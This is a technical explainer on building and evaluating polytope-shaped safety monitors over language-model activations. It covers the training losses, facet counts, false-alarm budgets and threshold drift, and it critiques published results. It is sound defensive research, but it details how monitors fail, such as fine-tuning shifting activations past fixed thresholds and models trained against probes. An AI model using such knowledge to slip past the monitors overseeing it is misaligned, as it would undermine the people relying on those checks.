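Builders need a method that finishes within hours. One exact approach is to compute the convex hull of the safe examples, but Chen and colleagues note that the standard algorithm takes time of order N^⌊d/2⌋, which is N^2,048 for Llama-2. They instead adapted the Convex Polytope Machine, which Kantchelian and colleagues introduced in 2014. It uses gradient descent to minimise a loss with three parts:

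Σ_safe Σₖ max(0, κ + wₖ·x) + Σ_harmful max(0, κ − w_z(x)·x) + λ‖w‖²

Here κ is the distance from zero that the raw scores should reach, and z(x) is the facet assigned to the harmful example x. The first part penalises a safe example for every facet on which it scores above −κ. The second part penalises a harmful example if it scores below κ on its assigned facet, whatever its scores on the other facets. The third part keeps the weights small.

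With K constraints, a safe example can incur up to K penalties, but a harmful example can incur only one. Changing K can therefore shift the balance between false alarms and missed harm, unless the builder reweights the penalties for safe and harmful examples.

If the assignments stay fixed, the loss is convex, so gradient descent can find the best facets for those assignments. Choosing the assignments is the hard part, and the method updates them during training.

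The Safety Polytope makes three changes. It replaces the activation x with the encoder's features f(x), learns a threshold bₖ for each facet, and penalises large features:

Σ_safe Σₖ max(0, κ + wₖ·f(x) − bₖ) + Σ_harmful max(0, κ − w_z(x)·f(x) + b_z(x)) + λ_f Σ‖f(x)‖₁² + λ_w‖w‖²

Since ReLU features are never negative, ‖f(x)‖₁ is their sum. Penalising it pushes most features to zero for any given text. Chen and colleagues added this penalty because a single feature often responds to several unrelated concepts, and sparser features tend to do so less. On BeaverTails, they trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 128.

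Training the encoder makes the loss non-convex even when the assignments are fixed, so different starting points can give different monitors. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained each monitor five times on activations from attack attempts and compared it with an ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the five runs.

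| Model | Safety Polytope | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 91.2% ± 2.7 | 97.3% ± 0.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 0.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% ± 0.3 | 87.6% ± 0.2 |

The neural network is an improper learner, since its safe region can have any shape. Its lead of 2 to 6 points means that the polytope's shape, its loss or its training method reduced accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show which. The large variation on Llama-2 suggests that training was part of the problem there. (Chen and colleagues built the polytope mainly to steer the model away from harmful answers, and it did that better than the neural network on average.)

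### Dividing the harmful examples among the facets

The simplest rule assigns each harmful example to the facet on which it scores highest, because this choice has the smallest penalty. But a facet that starts with high scores can get most of the examples, move to fit them, and then get even more.

The Convex Polytope Machine counters this by measuring how evenly the facets share the examples. If facet k has a share pₖ of them, the entropy of the assignment is

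H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

H is zero if one facet has every example and log₂ K if all K facets have equally many. Chen and colleagues aim for at least half the maximum, ½ log₂ K. While H is below this target, the algorithm picks a harmful example at random and then randomly picks one of the facets that already flag it. If moving the example to that facet raises H, the algorithm does so. It stops when H reaches the target or after a fixed number of attempts.

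In this invented example, a monitor with four facets scores four harmful texts. The table shows each text's score on each facet minus that facet's threshold, so a positive number means the facet flags the text.

| Harmful text | Facet 1 | Facet 2 | Facet 3 | Facet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| J | 4 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| L | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| M | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

All four texts start with facet 1, so H = 0, and the target is ½ log₂ 4 = 1. Suppose the algorithm picks G first and draws facet 2. The split becomes three to one and H rises to 0.81, so G moves. Next it picks J, which has to stay because only facet 1 flags it. Then it picks L and draws facet 2. The split is now two to two, H = 1, and the algorithm stops. (The published pseudocode computes H slightly differently, by adding the trial assignment to the list without removing the old one.)

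Facets 3 and 4 end up with no examples. M could have moved to facet 3, but the algorithm reached its target first. Nothing could have moved to facet 4, because it doesn't flag any of the texts.

Something similar may have happened in the real monitors. Chen and colleagues observed that many facets rarely flagged anything in the training data, and they suspected that the design of the loss was the cause. When a facet has no harmful examples, only the safe examples and the penalty on its weights affect it. They push its weights towards zero and keep its threshold at κ or higher, so it flags nothing. It can recover only if changes to the encoder give some harmful text a positive score on it.

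The entropy target does little to prevent this, because an even split among √K facets is enough to meet it. With K = 50, about seven facets could share all the harmful examples while the other 43 stayed inactive. The inactive facets make K a misleading measure of how many constraints the monitor uses, though they don't cause false alarms.

The assignment rule also does not depend on the type of harm in a text, and training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Chen and colleagues still found some specialisation. In one monitor, one facet responded most strongly to bullying and another to kidnapping. The encoder seemed to help, since in a monitor without one, a single facet was strongly associated with eight of the 14 BeaverTails categories. However, these associations are relative, because the scores were scaled so that the best facet for each category always got a 1, even if it detected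 that category badly.

Builders who have category labels can avoid much of the problem by fitting one facet per category, using that category's harmful examples and all the safe ones. Each of the 14 resulting fits is much easier than fitting all the facets together. Some categories may still need several facets, and clustering the examples within each category, as Uehara and colleagues did, gives those facets separate starting points. Using the labels this way seems a better default than random reassignment.

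### How much the hardness results say about real activations

Like the sample bounds, hardness results describe the worst case, and their proofs usually rely on data constructed to make the solution hard to find. Real activations may be much easier to fit.

Linear probes, which use a single facet (K = 1), show that fitting can work in practice even when it is intractable in the worst case. Fitting one facet is easy in theory only if some facet classifies every example correctly, and none does on the raw BeaverTails labels. When labels can be wrong, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* cites strong evidence that even improper learning of one halfspace is intractable on general data. Yet builders routinely fit useful probes to noisy labels. Worst-case intractability is therefore weak evidence that fitting will fail for K = 20.

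Fitting becomes tractable under various assumptions about the data. If activations followed a standard bell curve in every direction, a builder could find the relevant directions without solving credit assignment. Each facet cuts off part of the data, so the safe examples vary less along the facets' directions, while their variance stays at 1 in every direction perpendicular to these. A single facet through the centre, for example, reduces the variance along its direction to 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. Comparing variances therefore reveals the space that the facets' directions span, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the remaining problem has K dimensions instead of d.

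For such Gaussian data, Vempala's 2010 method runs in polynomial time for up to 2^O(√(log d)) facets, or around ten at d = 4,096 if the hidden constant is 1. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a method that also handles noisy labels. It outputs a polytope with K facets whose error is close to the lowest possible for that K. Its bound depends on the area of the polytope's boundary, weighted by how densely the data lie there. This area grows at most as √(log K), a limit that roughly doubles between 2 and 20 facets.

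*Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) shows how much such assumptions can help with one facet. Its algorithm finds a nearly optimal facet for arbitrary labels in time poly(d) + 2^poly(1/ε), but it requires inputs whose coordinates are random +1s and −1s, and access to the label of any input it chooses.

Log-concave distributions are a broader family that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex set. Efficient methods exist for a fixed number of facets on such data, but only if every facet passes through the mean. That condition is unrealistic for a monitor, because on Gaussian data 20 perpendicular facets through the mean would leave only about one text in a million inside the safe polytope. For facets with arbitrary thresholds, *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* lists as an open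 question whether any method can beat the standard one of fitting a polynomial, even for K = 2.

Diakonikolas and colleagues give a much faster algorithm for K = 2. It runs in time polynomial in d, 1/γ and 1/ε if the data have a margin and are "factorizable", meaning that the part of the activation that determines the label is statistically independent of the rest. For language models, the topic and style of a text would have to carry no information about its scores on the two facets. This is unlikely to hold exactly, since texts about weapons are more often harmful than texts about bread.

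Smoothed analysis relaxes the goal by requiring the learner to do only as well as the best region would if someone added a little random noise to each activation, so fine details of the boundary stop mattering. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* gives an algorithm for any region that depends on k directions, if very large activations are exponentially rare. For a fixed k, noise level and error, the number of examples is polynomial in d, but the exponent grows so quickly as the noise shrinks that the guarantee has little practical use.

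Real activations probably don't satisfy any of these conditions exactly, so the theory can't establish whether gradient descent finds good facets in a particular model. A builder can test this by choosing 20 facets at random, relabeling every real activation according to those facets, and training a monitor on the new labels. A perfect 20-facet solution exists by construction, so any remaining training errors would point to a problem with the fitting method.

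## Choosing the number of constraints from measured results

Three studies trained monitors with different numbers of facets, and their results could justify using 20 to 30 facets, two for each kind of harm, or just one. On data that mixed all harms together, extra facets raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The gains were far larger for some kinds of harm, but much of that seems to be because the single facet used for comparison had failed to train. The most defensible approach is to start with one well-trained facet and add others only if they detect more harm on separate data.

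### The case for 20 to 30 facets

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on the number of facets, K, in the Safety Polytope. In one, they varied K from 1 to 50 and used the polytope to steer activations back into the safe region while the model wrote. They measured how often attacks still produced harmful answers, averaged over seven attack methods and five seeds (training runs that differ only in their random starting point). With no defence, the average success rates were 7.8% for Llama-2, 47.9% for Ministral and 14.7% for Qwen2. On Llama-2, the rate fell below 0.1% at 20 facets. On the other two models, it kept falling up to about 30 facets.

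This is the best evidence for a large K, because all three models improved. But the steering method adds up the violations of all the facets and pushes the activation to reduce the total. Twenty copies of one facet would push 20 times as hard without describing the safe region any better. The published settings give one steering strength per model, not one per K, so stronger steering may explain part of the improvement. Steering with a single facet at greater strength would test this.

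The feature space also affected the results. On Ministral, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time with the encoder and 51.5% of the time without it, which is no better than no defence.

The other experiment measured classification accuracy on BeaverTails for K from 1 to 60, testing each of the 14 harm categories separately. Chen and colleagues describe steady improvement up to about 30 facets, but the averages of their published category results, in percent, show a different pattern. The last three columns leave out animal abuse and misinformation.

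| K | Llama-2, all 14 | Ministral, all 14 | Qwen2, all 14 | Llama-2, 12 | Ministral, 12 | Qwen2, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 88.2 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| 20 | 87.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 84.8 |
| 30 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 87.7 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| 40 | 87.2 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| 50 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
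| 60 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 84.6 |

Across all 14 categories, accuracy peaks at 10 facets on Llama-2 and Ministral and at 50 on Qwen2.

Llama-2 gained the most, 5.1 points between 1 and 10 facets. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from two categories: animal abuse, which rose from 60% to 92%, and misinformation, which rose from 55% to 75.5%. The other 12 categories gained an average of 1.6 points.

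The low single-facet scores look like failed training. On Ministral, the single facet for animal abuse scored exactly 50.0% with all five seeds. A monitor that classifies every text the same way gets that score on a balanced test set, and a facet that had learned a useful direction would be unlikely to get it five times. One facet can be enough to detect animal abuse, since on Qwen2 it scored 93.5%, higher than with any larger K. On Llama-2, the five single-facet runs had a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 18 points. One run may have worked well, since four runs at 52% and one at 92% would give those figures.

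The misinformation results are harder to interpret. A single facet scored between 50% and 56% on all three models, while 10 or more facets scored between 63% and 75.5%. This gap makes misinformation the best candidate for a harm that needs several facets. But the single facet on Qwen2 scored exactly 50.0% with every seed, so training probably failed there too.

Without these two categories, one facet beats every larger K on Ministral, and Qwen2 gains at most 2.2 points from a larger K. This comparison is biased towards K = 1 because it drops the categories where single facets did worst. It suggests what one facet could achieve if training succeeded, which the experiment as a whole did not measure.

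The published numbers also have two problems. First, according to the paper's text, accuracy on Ministral rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40, but the category results average 82.9% and 83.6%. The gain is therefore either 5.7 or 0.8 points. Second, six results for Llama-2 match those for Ministral at the same K, in both mean and standard deviation, to one decimal place. For example, both models have 75.5% ± 1.1 for misinformation with 10 facets. This many matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, so a copying error seems probable. Three of the six are at K = 10, which makes that row of the table less reliable.

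Chen and colleagues also trained monitors on all the BeaverTails data at once. This comparison is more useful because a monitor that must cover every harm should benefit most from extra facets. The neural network and the polytope had similar numbers of parameters.

| Model | One facet | Safety Polytope | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.2% ± 0.2 | 82.2% ± 0.4 | 83.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.2% ± 0.5 | 82.2% ± 0.8 | 83.9% |
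| Qwen2-1.5B | 79.5% ± 0.8 | 80.3% ± 1.0 | 83.1% |

The gains on Llama-2 and Ministral are more than four times their standard errors, so they are probably real. The gain on Qwen2 could be noise. The neural network improved on the polytope by another 1.7 to 2.8 points, so the activations contained information that the extra facets didn't use.

The one-facet setup still includes the encoder, which can make a single facet as effective as several would be without it, so these results don't show how much a plain linear probe would gain from more facets.

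### The case for two facets per category

Uehara and colleagues first started the facets in random directions on Qwen2-1.5B and tried values of K from 2 to 25 for each category. The best K ranged from 5 to 25. They then replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which learns features that are mostly zero for any text but can reconstruct the original activation. After training it on all the activations, they started one facet from each cluster of harmful examples in its feature space. This gave K = 2 for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B and 10 of the 14 on Qwen2-1.5B.

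The strongest evidence for using only two facets comes from three categories on Qwen3.5-9B. Clustering without the autoencoder produced 29 or 30 facets for each category, so the results with two facets can be compared directly with the results with many.

| Category | Plain clustering | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 92.2% with 29 facets | 95.7% with 2 |
| Self-harm | 96.5% with 30 facets | 97.5% with 2 |
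| Terrorism | 96.4% with 30 facets | 96.4% with 2 |

The starting directions also differ, so this doesn't isolate the effect of K, but it does show that dozens of facets per category were unnecessary on this model.

On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the autoencoder's choices averaged 86.8% accuracy across the 14 categories, compared with 88.4% for the best random starts. Almost half of the difference comes from the child abuse category, where the autoencoder's two facets reached 83.3% and five randomly started facets reached 93.1%. Part of the difference may be luck, because the random-start figures are the best results over many values of K and several layers.

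Neither method tested K = 1. The random starts began at K = 2, and the autoencoder method chose K with the silhouette score. For each example, this score compares a, the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The term b is undefined when there is only one cluster, because it requires a second. Uehara and colleagues list one cluster among the options, but the score can't select it. Even if the harmful examples formed a single round cloud, the method would return at least two clusters, so a result of K = 2 means two or fewer.

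The silhouette score also measures only how well the harmful examples form groups, before any facet is trained, so the K it selects may not give the highest accuracy.

The count of 12 out of 14 is also incomplete, because the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B cover only 13 categories and omit adult content. The facets selected for those 13 total 27, but the combined monitor for this model had 36. The facets selected for Qwen2-1.5B total 36, so the number may have come from the smaller model. If so, it is not an estimate of how many facets Qwen3.5-9B needs.

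Two facets for each of 14 categories would total 28, which seems to agree with the range of 20 to 30. That total can be compared only with the steering experiment, where one polytope had to handle every attack. In the classification experiment, Chen and colleagues tried up to 60 facets for a single category.

How the facets are trained may matter more than how many there are. On Qwen3.5-9B, the separate monitors averaged 97.0% on their own categories, while the combined monitor with 36 flat facets averaged 93.4% on the category tests. The separate monitors' task is easier, though, because each detects only one kind of harm. Their false alarms would also add up if 14 of them ran together.

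The encoder performs more than 99% of the multiplications whether there are two facets or 30, so saving computation is not a good reason to prefer two.

### The case for one facet

Of the three experiments, only the one in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* showed almost no effect of K. The researchers trained Mistral-7B to produce activations that a monitor scored as harmless, and kept updating the monitor as the model changed. They tried K = 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 facets on encoded features. For each K, they plotted how harmful the model's answers were against how much of its general ability it kept. The six curves overlapped, with 64 facets only slightly ahead, and a single linear probe did about as well.

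Some other results in the paper favour more facets. The researchers compared one linear facet with 16 encoded facets on two models, using either a monitor that continued from its previous weights or one retrained from scratch after each step. They scored the answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1, and the paper gives two sets of scores for the same trained models.

| Model and monitor | One facet, first scores | 16 facets, first scores | One facet, second scores | 16 facets, second scores |
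|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, continued | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3, continued | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3, retrained | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The 16 facets did better in three of the four comparisons on the first set of scores and in two on the second. Scores for the same model moved by as much as 0.16, more than most differences between monitors. Only the Llama-3 result with a continued monitor clearly favours 16 facets.

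The earlier honesty results, 0.63 for one linear facet and 0.75 for several, are also less certain than they seem. Each comes from the best of 24 or 30 saved versions of the model, chosen using the same 100 prompts that produced the score. Even without that selection, each score would have a standard error of almost 0.05 with 100 prompts.

These experiments used the monitor to train a model, so they measure detection only indirectly. Ermellino and colleagues tested detection directly. For each domain, they fitted one linear facet to 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples and chose the layer using another 100. They repeated this with four different splits of the data. F1 scores were above 0.90 for finance, regulation and law, but in the mid-0.70s for social media and the low or mid-0.70s for toxic language that avoids obvious slurs and threats.

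Each domain and each language had its own direction, so a monitor for all of them would still need several facets or one direction that works across them. The study's results support using one facet per well-defined task. The study didn't include tests of additional facets where a single one did poorly, so the results don't show whether toxicity needs more facets or better features.

The method used to fit a single facet can matter as much as adding more facets. Ermellino and colleagues compared logistic regression with a support vector machine, two standard ways of fitting a linear boundary. The choice changed F1 by up to 5.9 points on BERT-base, an older and smaller language model, but by about one point at most on Llama-3.2-1B. Comparing 1 facet with 20 is therefore not very informative if the single facet was fitted badly.

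A high score for one facet can also reflect the wording of the examples. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a linear probe on a Llama model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.958 to 0.973, while a classifier that used only the words in each prompt reached 0.834 to 0.846. Vocabulary alone was enough to get most of the probe's improvement over guessing, so this dataset is too easy to test whether a subtler harm needs a second facet.

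### Overfitting and failed training

More facets can represent any region that fewer facets can, because the extra ones can be copies. If accuracy falls as the number of facets K rises, the cause must be the data or the training. On Llama-2, average accuracy across the 14 categories fell from 88.2% at 10 facets to 85.5% at 60, a drop of about five standard errors, so seed noise is unlikely to explain it.

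Overfitting, where the monitor fits accidental details of its training examples, may be the cause, but 50 extra facets add little to the encoder's already ample freedom to overfit. The training loss could also be responsible, since it can give safe texts more weight as K rises and so push the monitor towards flagging less. The published settings also list only one margin target and one weight penalty per category, so other values of K may have needed different settings.

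The largest drops in accuracy look more like failed training. On Ministral, accuracy for controversial political topics fell from 86.9% ± 0.4 with one facet to 57% ± 8 with 30, not far above guessing. For drug abuse, it fell from 93.7% ± 0.8 with one facet to 68% ± 14 with 10. Such large differences between seeds suggest that only some runs found a good solution.

Test accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Comparing training and validation accuracy helps:

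| Training accuracy as K rises | Validation accuracy as K rises | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | the extra facets help |
| rises | falls | overfitting |
| falls, or varies widely between seeds | falls | failed training |
| stays flat | stays flat | duplicate or inactive facets |

Overfitting calls for more data or a stronger weight penalty. Failed training calls for better starting directions, a lower learning rate or more seeds. Reducing K may hide either problem without fixing it.

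Seed noise also limits which differences an experiment can detect. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, which is typical of the category results. With five seeds for each K, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a real gain of 2 points would be hard to detect. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 18 seeds for each K. On the full dataset, where the standard deviations were between 0.2 and 1.0, five seeds were usually enough.

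### Choosing K on the test data

In the final Safety Polytope results for the 14 categories, K varies by category. In 41 of the 42 combinations of model and category, the reported accuracy equals the highest test accuracy among the seven values of K. Chen and colleagues therefore appear to have chosen K using the test data, which makes the final figures too optimistic.

The best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. If seven values of K were equally good and accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the best five-seed average would be about 1.8 points too high. The table compares the final results with those from the best single K for all the categories.

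| Model | Best K for each category | Best single K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 89.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 87.7% | 84.9% |

Chance could explain most of the difference on Llama-2. The differences on the other models are larger, but those models' results also vary more between seeds. Some categories may need more facets than others, but only a fresh test set could confirm this.

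The selected values of K also vary in ways that are hard to attribute to the harms themselves. For animal abuse, the best K was 1 on Qwen2 and 20 on Ministral. Uehara and colleagues write that random starts favoured two facets for self-harm and violence, but their table of the best results across layers lists 15 for both. When accuracy barely depends on K, small chance differences determine which value is selected.

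### Counting the facets that do something

The nominal K can be much larger than the number of facets that affect the monitor's output. Chen and colleagues found that many facets were inactive, while Uehara and colleagues found that many fired together. For discrimination and violence, the average number of facets that flagged each harmful text grew in proportion to K, but accuracy stayed flat. If the extra facets had covered different harms, each text would still have triggered only a few of them.

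To count effective facets, Uehara and colleagues grouped directions with a cosine above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18°). This is a useful check for near-copies, but the count is sensitive to the cutoff. Shah and colleagues, for example, effectively built a monitor with 55 facets by taking the highest score from their 55 probes. If a shared direction accounted for exactly 95% of each probe's squared length, and the remainders were perpendicular to each other, any two probes would have a cosine of exactly 0.95, and a slightly lower cutoff could change the count from 55 to 1.

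Cosines also don't reflect thresholds or how the data is distributed. Two facets at an angle of 40° can flag almost the same texts if few activations lie between their boundaries, so a builder should also check how the verdicts change when a facet is removed. In an invented example, a monitor with five facets flags 892 of 1,000 harmful validation texts.

| Facet | Harmful texts it flags | Harmful texts lost if only this facet is removed | False alarms avoided |
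|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 790 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 150 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 12 |

Facet 4 is inactive and facet 5 only adds false alarms, so the builder can remove both. Facets 1 and 2 flag 788 of the same texts, so removing only one of them would lose very few harmful texts, but removing both would lose most of them. The builder should therefore remove one facet at a time and recount after each removal. Once facet 2 is gone, removing facet 1 would lose 740 texts instead of 12. Facets 1 and 3 together still catch 890, so this monitor has two effective facets.

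The number of constraints chosen depends on the validation data. A facet for a rare harm may look inactive because the sample contains no examples of that harm, so each category needs enough examples before the builder removes any facets.

### A procedure for choosing K

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Split the data into training, validation and test sets.** Keep all the answers to one question in the same set. Use the validation set to choose K, the layer and every other setting, and use the test set once at the end.

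2. **Fit a strong single facet.** Start with logistic regression and a support vector machine on raw activations. Their losses are convex, so with enough training the random starting point doesn't matter. If the monitor will use a trained encoder, also fit a single facet with the encoder from at least five seeds. Investigate any run that gives every text the same verdict.

3. **Find out how much room there is for improvement.** Train a classifier on word counts and a small neural network on the same activations. If word counts do nearly as well as the facet, collect harder examples first. If the neural network does no better than the single facet, extra facets probably won't help much.

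4. **Try larger values of K.** Two, four and eight are reasonable first choices. Give each K the same number of seeds and the same effort in tuning its settings. If the single facet misses a particular category, start a new facet from the examples it missed.

5. **Compare the monitors at the same false positive rate.** Adjust their thresholds on safe validation texts, then measure how much harm each one catches, both overall and by category.

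6. **Count the effective facets.** Remove inactive facets and duplicates, then check that the smaller monitor works as well. If eight facets reduce to two, also train a monitor with K = 2 from the start.

7. **Stop when extra facets no longer give a worthwhile gain.** Decide in advance how large a gain would justify a more complicated monitor, for example 1.5 percentage points. Keep the smaller K unless the gain is at least that large and also more than twice its standard error. If two successive increases in K fail this test, stop.

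For the last step, the builder should compare the monitors on the same texts. Suppose one facet catches 8,000 of 10,000 harmful validation texts and two facets catch 8,120. The two-facet monitor catches 400 texts that the one-facet monitor missed, but misses 280 that it caught. The net gain is 120 texts, and its standard error is approximately the square root of the number of disagreements, √680 ≈ 26. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance for these two trained monitors, but at 1.2 percentage points it is below the minimum of 1.5. The builder would keep one facet unless the gain was concentrated in a serious harm.

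The result is much less certain for a rare category of harm. With 500 harmful texts, the second monitor might catch 30 that the first missed and miss 18 that the first caught. The net gain is 12 texts, or 2.4 percentage points, but its standard error is about 7 texts, so it could easily be chance. The builder should collect more examples of that harm before adding a facet for it.

Comparing monitors on the same texts doesn't account for differences between seeds, so the gain should also hold on average across several runs. Requiring a gain of at least 1.5 points in accuracy on the full BeaverTails data would favour one facet on Llama-2 and Qwen2 and several on Ministral.

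## Testing the monitor for false alarms and shifted inputs

Thirty facets that each flag 0.1% of harmless texts can together flag about 3% of them, so adding facets requires stricter thresholds to keep the false alarm rate the same. Those thresholds can stop working when a developer fine-tunes the model or users start writing a new kind of text, because activations can move across a fixed boundary even though harmful and harmless texts remain easy to tell apart. Refitting the monitor usually fixes this. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether extra facets make the problem better or worse.

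### How false alarms add up

A safe polytope flags a text if any of its facets does. If each of K facets flags a share p of harmless texts, the monitor's false positive rate is therefore at most Kp, however the facets are related. It is also at least p, because the monitor flags everything that any single facet flags. If the facets make their mistakes independently, a harmless text gets through with probability (1 − p)^K, so the total rate is

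1 − (1 − p)^K

The table shows the number of false alarms in a million harmless requests when p is 0.1%.

| K | Facets flag the same texts | Facets are independent | Facets never flag the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9,955 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 29,569 | 30,000 |

Real monitors probably fall between the first two columns, since Uehara and colleagues found that many facets fired together. Even so, small false-positive rates for each facet can add up to a large total. If the 36 facets in their combined monitor were independent, a rate of 0.2% each would be enough to produce its 6.8% false-positive rate.

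Suppose the same traffic also contains 1,000 harmful requests and the monitor flags 800 of them. With 1,000 false alarms, 44% of its flags are correct, but with 29,569 false alarms, that share falls below 3%.

### Keeping to a fixed budget

An operator who can tolerate 1,000 false alarms per million has to raise each facet's threshold as K grows. The next table gives that threshold in standard deviations above the harmless average, assuming that the facets are independent and that harmless scores on each one follow a bell curve. The last column gives the share of one kind of harmful content that the monitor would catch. This content scores an average of 4 standard deviations above the harmless average on one facet, with the same spread as harmless content, and looks harmless on the others.

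| K | False positives allowed per facet | Threshold | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 61% |
| 30 | 0.0033% | 3.99 | 50% |

A second facet can still be well worth adding despite this drawback. If two equally common kinds of harm each show up on a different facet, one facet catches 41% of all harm and two catch 76%. Adding 28 more facets that find nothing new would reduce the 76% to 50%. Exact copies of the first two would not lower the rate, because they flag the same texts.

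Setting each threshold separately takes a lot of data. With 30 facets and 100,000 harmless validation texts, each facet's allowance is about three texts, too few to place a threshold reliably. It is better to set all the thresholds together:

1. For each facet, subtract the average harmless score and divide by the standard deviation.
2. For each harmless text, keep only its highest score on any facet.
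3. Choose a common threshold that 100 of the 100,000 texts exceed.

This accounts for any overlap between the facets. A count of 100 has a standard error of about 10, so the true false positive rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%.

### What the false alarms cost

Uehara and colleagues tested a polytope on Qwen2-1.5B with 482 prompts, some harmful and some helpful. They compared it with NemoGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from NVIDIA.

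| Defence | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| Polytope | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| NemoGuard on the answer | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| NemoGuard on the prompt | 82.4% | 89.4% |

The language model already refused most harmful prompts by itself. The polytope blocked another 1.7% of the harmful prompts and another 7.2% of the harmless ones. At those rates, in traffic with a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, it would block 17 more harmful requests and 72,000 more harmless ones. Its check took only 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 for NemoGuard, but few operators would accept that many false alarms to block 17 more harmful requests.

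The measured gain is also small, at most eight prompts. The results for helpful prompts can't all be simple percentages of one test set. In a set of 482 or fewer prompts, a single prompt changes the result by at least 0.2 percentage points, so 89.3% and 89.4% must come from different sets of prompts or from some kind of averaging.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When they rejected every question that the Safety Polytope flagged, Ministral's score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. If the polytope was as likely to flag questions the model would have answered correctly as those it would have answered incorrectly, it flagged about 55% of all the questions. Exam questions are almost never harmful, so nearly all of these flags were false alarms.

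Steering with the same polytope kept the score at 63.3%. Steering lets the model continue, so a false alarm does little damage. The false positive rate an operator can accept therefore depends on what the system does after a flag.

Models refuse many harmful requests anyway, so a monitor's detection rate alone can overstate how useful it is. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares linear probes with the model's refusals at the same false alarm rate. Probes that read the activation at the end of the user's instruction caught 26% to 37% of harm, depending on their training data, which was between 5.6 percentage points worse and 0.6 points better than the refusals. Probes that read a later position caught 30% to 43%, between 2.5 points worse and 8.2 points better. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, caught 40%, which was 6.8 points better. The later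 position seems to be the better choice for probes, though its improvement over the refusals was modest.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar text

A carefully set threshold can fail when the harmless text changes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe on a middle layer with a threshold intended to block 1% of a general set of instructions. The same threshold blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark and 15% of a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. If the scores followed a bell curve, an increase of about one and a half standard deviations in the scores of harmless prompts would be enough to cause the jump to 26%.

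The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. But it also separated two harmless datasets from each other with an AUROC of 0.792, so its direction partly reflected topic or style. A probe on an early layer separated the two harmless datasets better (0.866) than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (0.643).

Probes for narrow kinds of harm may be especially fragile. The 55 probes that Shah and colleagues trained averaged 89% to 90% accuracy on ordinary test data, but only 60% to 65% on data from a different source. Each probe used only 10 harmful prompts, so these results probably underestimate the accuracy of a well-trained facet.

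### When the activations move

Changing the model can have the same effect. In the earlier example with two facets, x₁ ≤ 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 1.5, suppose fine-tuning subtracts 1 from both coordinates of every activation.

| Point | Label | Before | After | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | safe |
| B | safe | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | safe |
| C | safe | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | safe |
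| D | harmful | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | missed |
| E | harmful | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | missed |
| F | harmful | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | missed |

The monitor now misses every harmful text, even though the points' relative positions haven't changed. Lowering both thresholds to 0.5 makes all six verdicts correct again. If the activations had moved by +1 instead, the monitor would have flagged B and C by mistake.

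This works for any number of facets. If every activation moves by the same vector v, then

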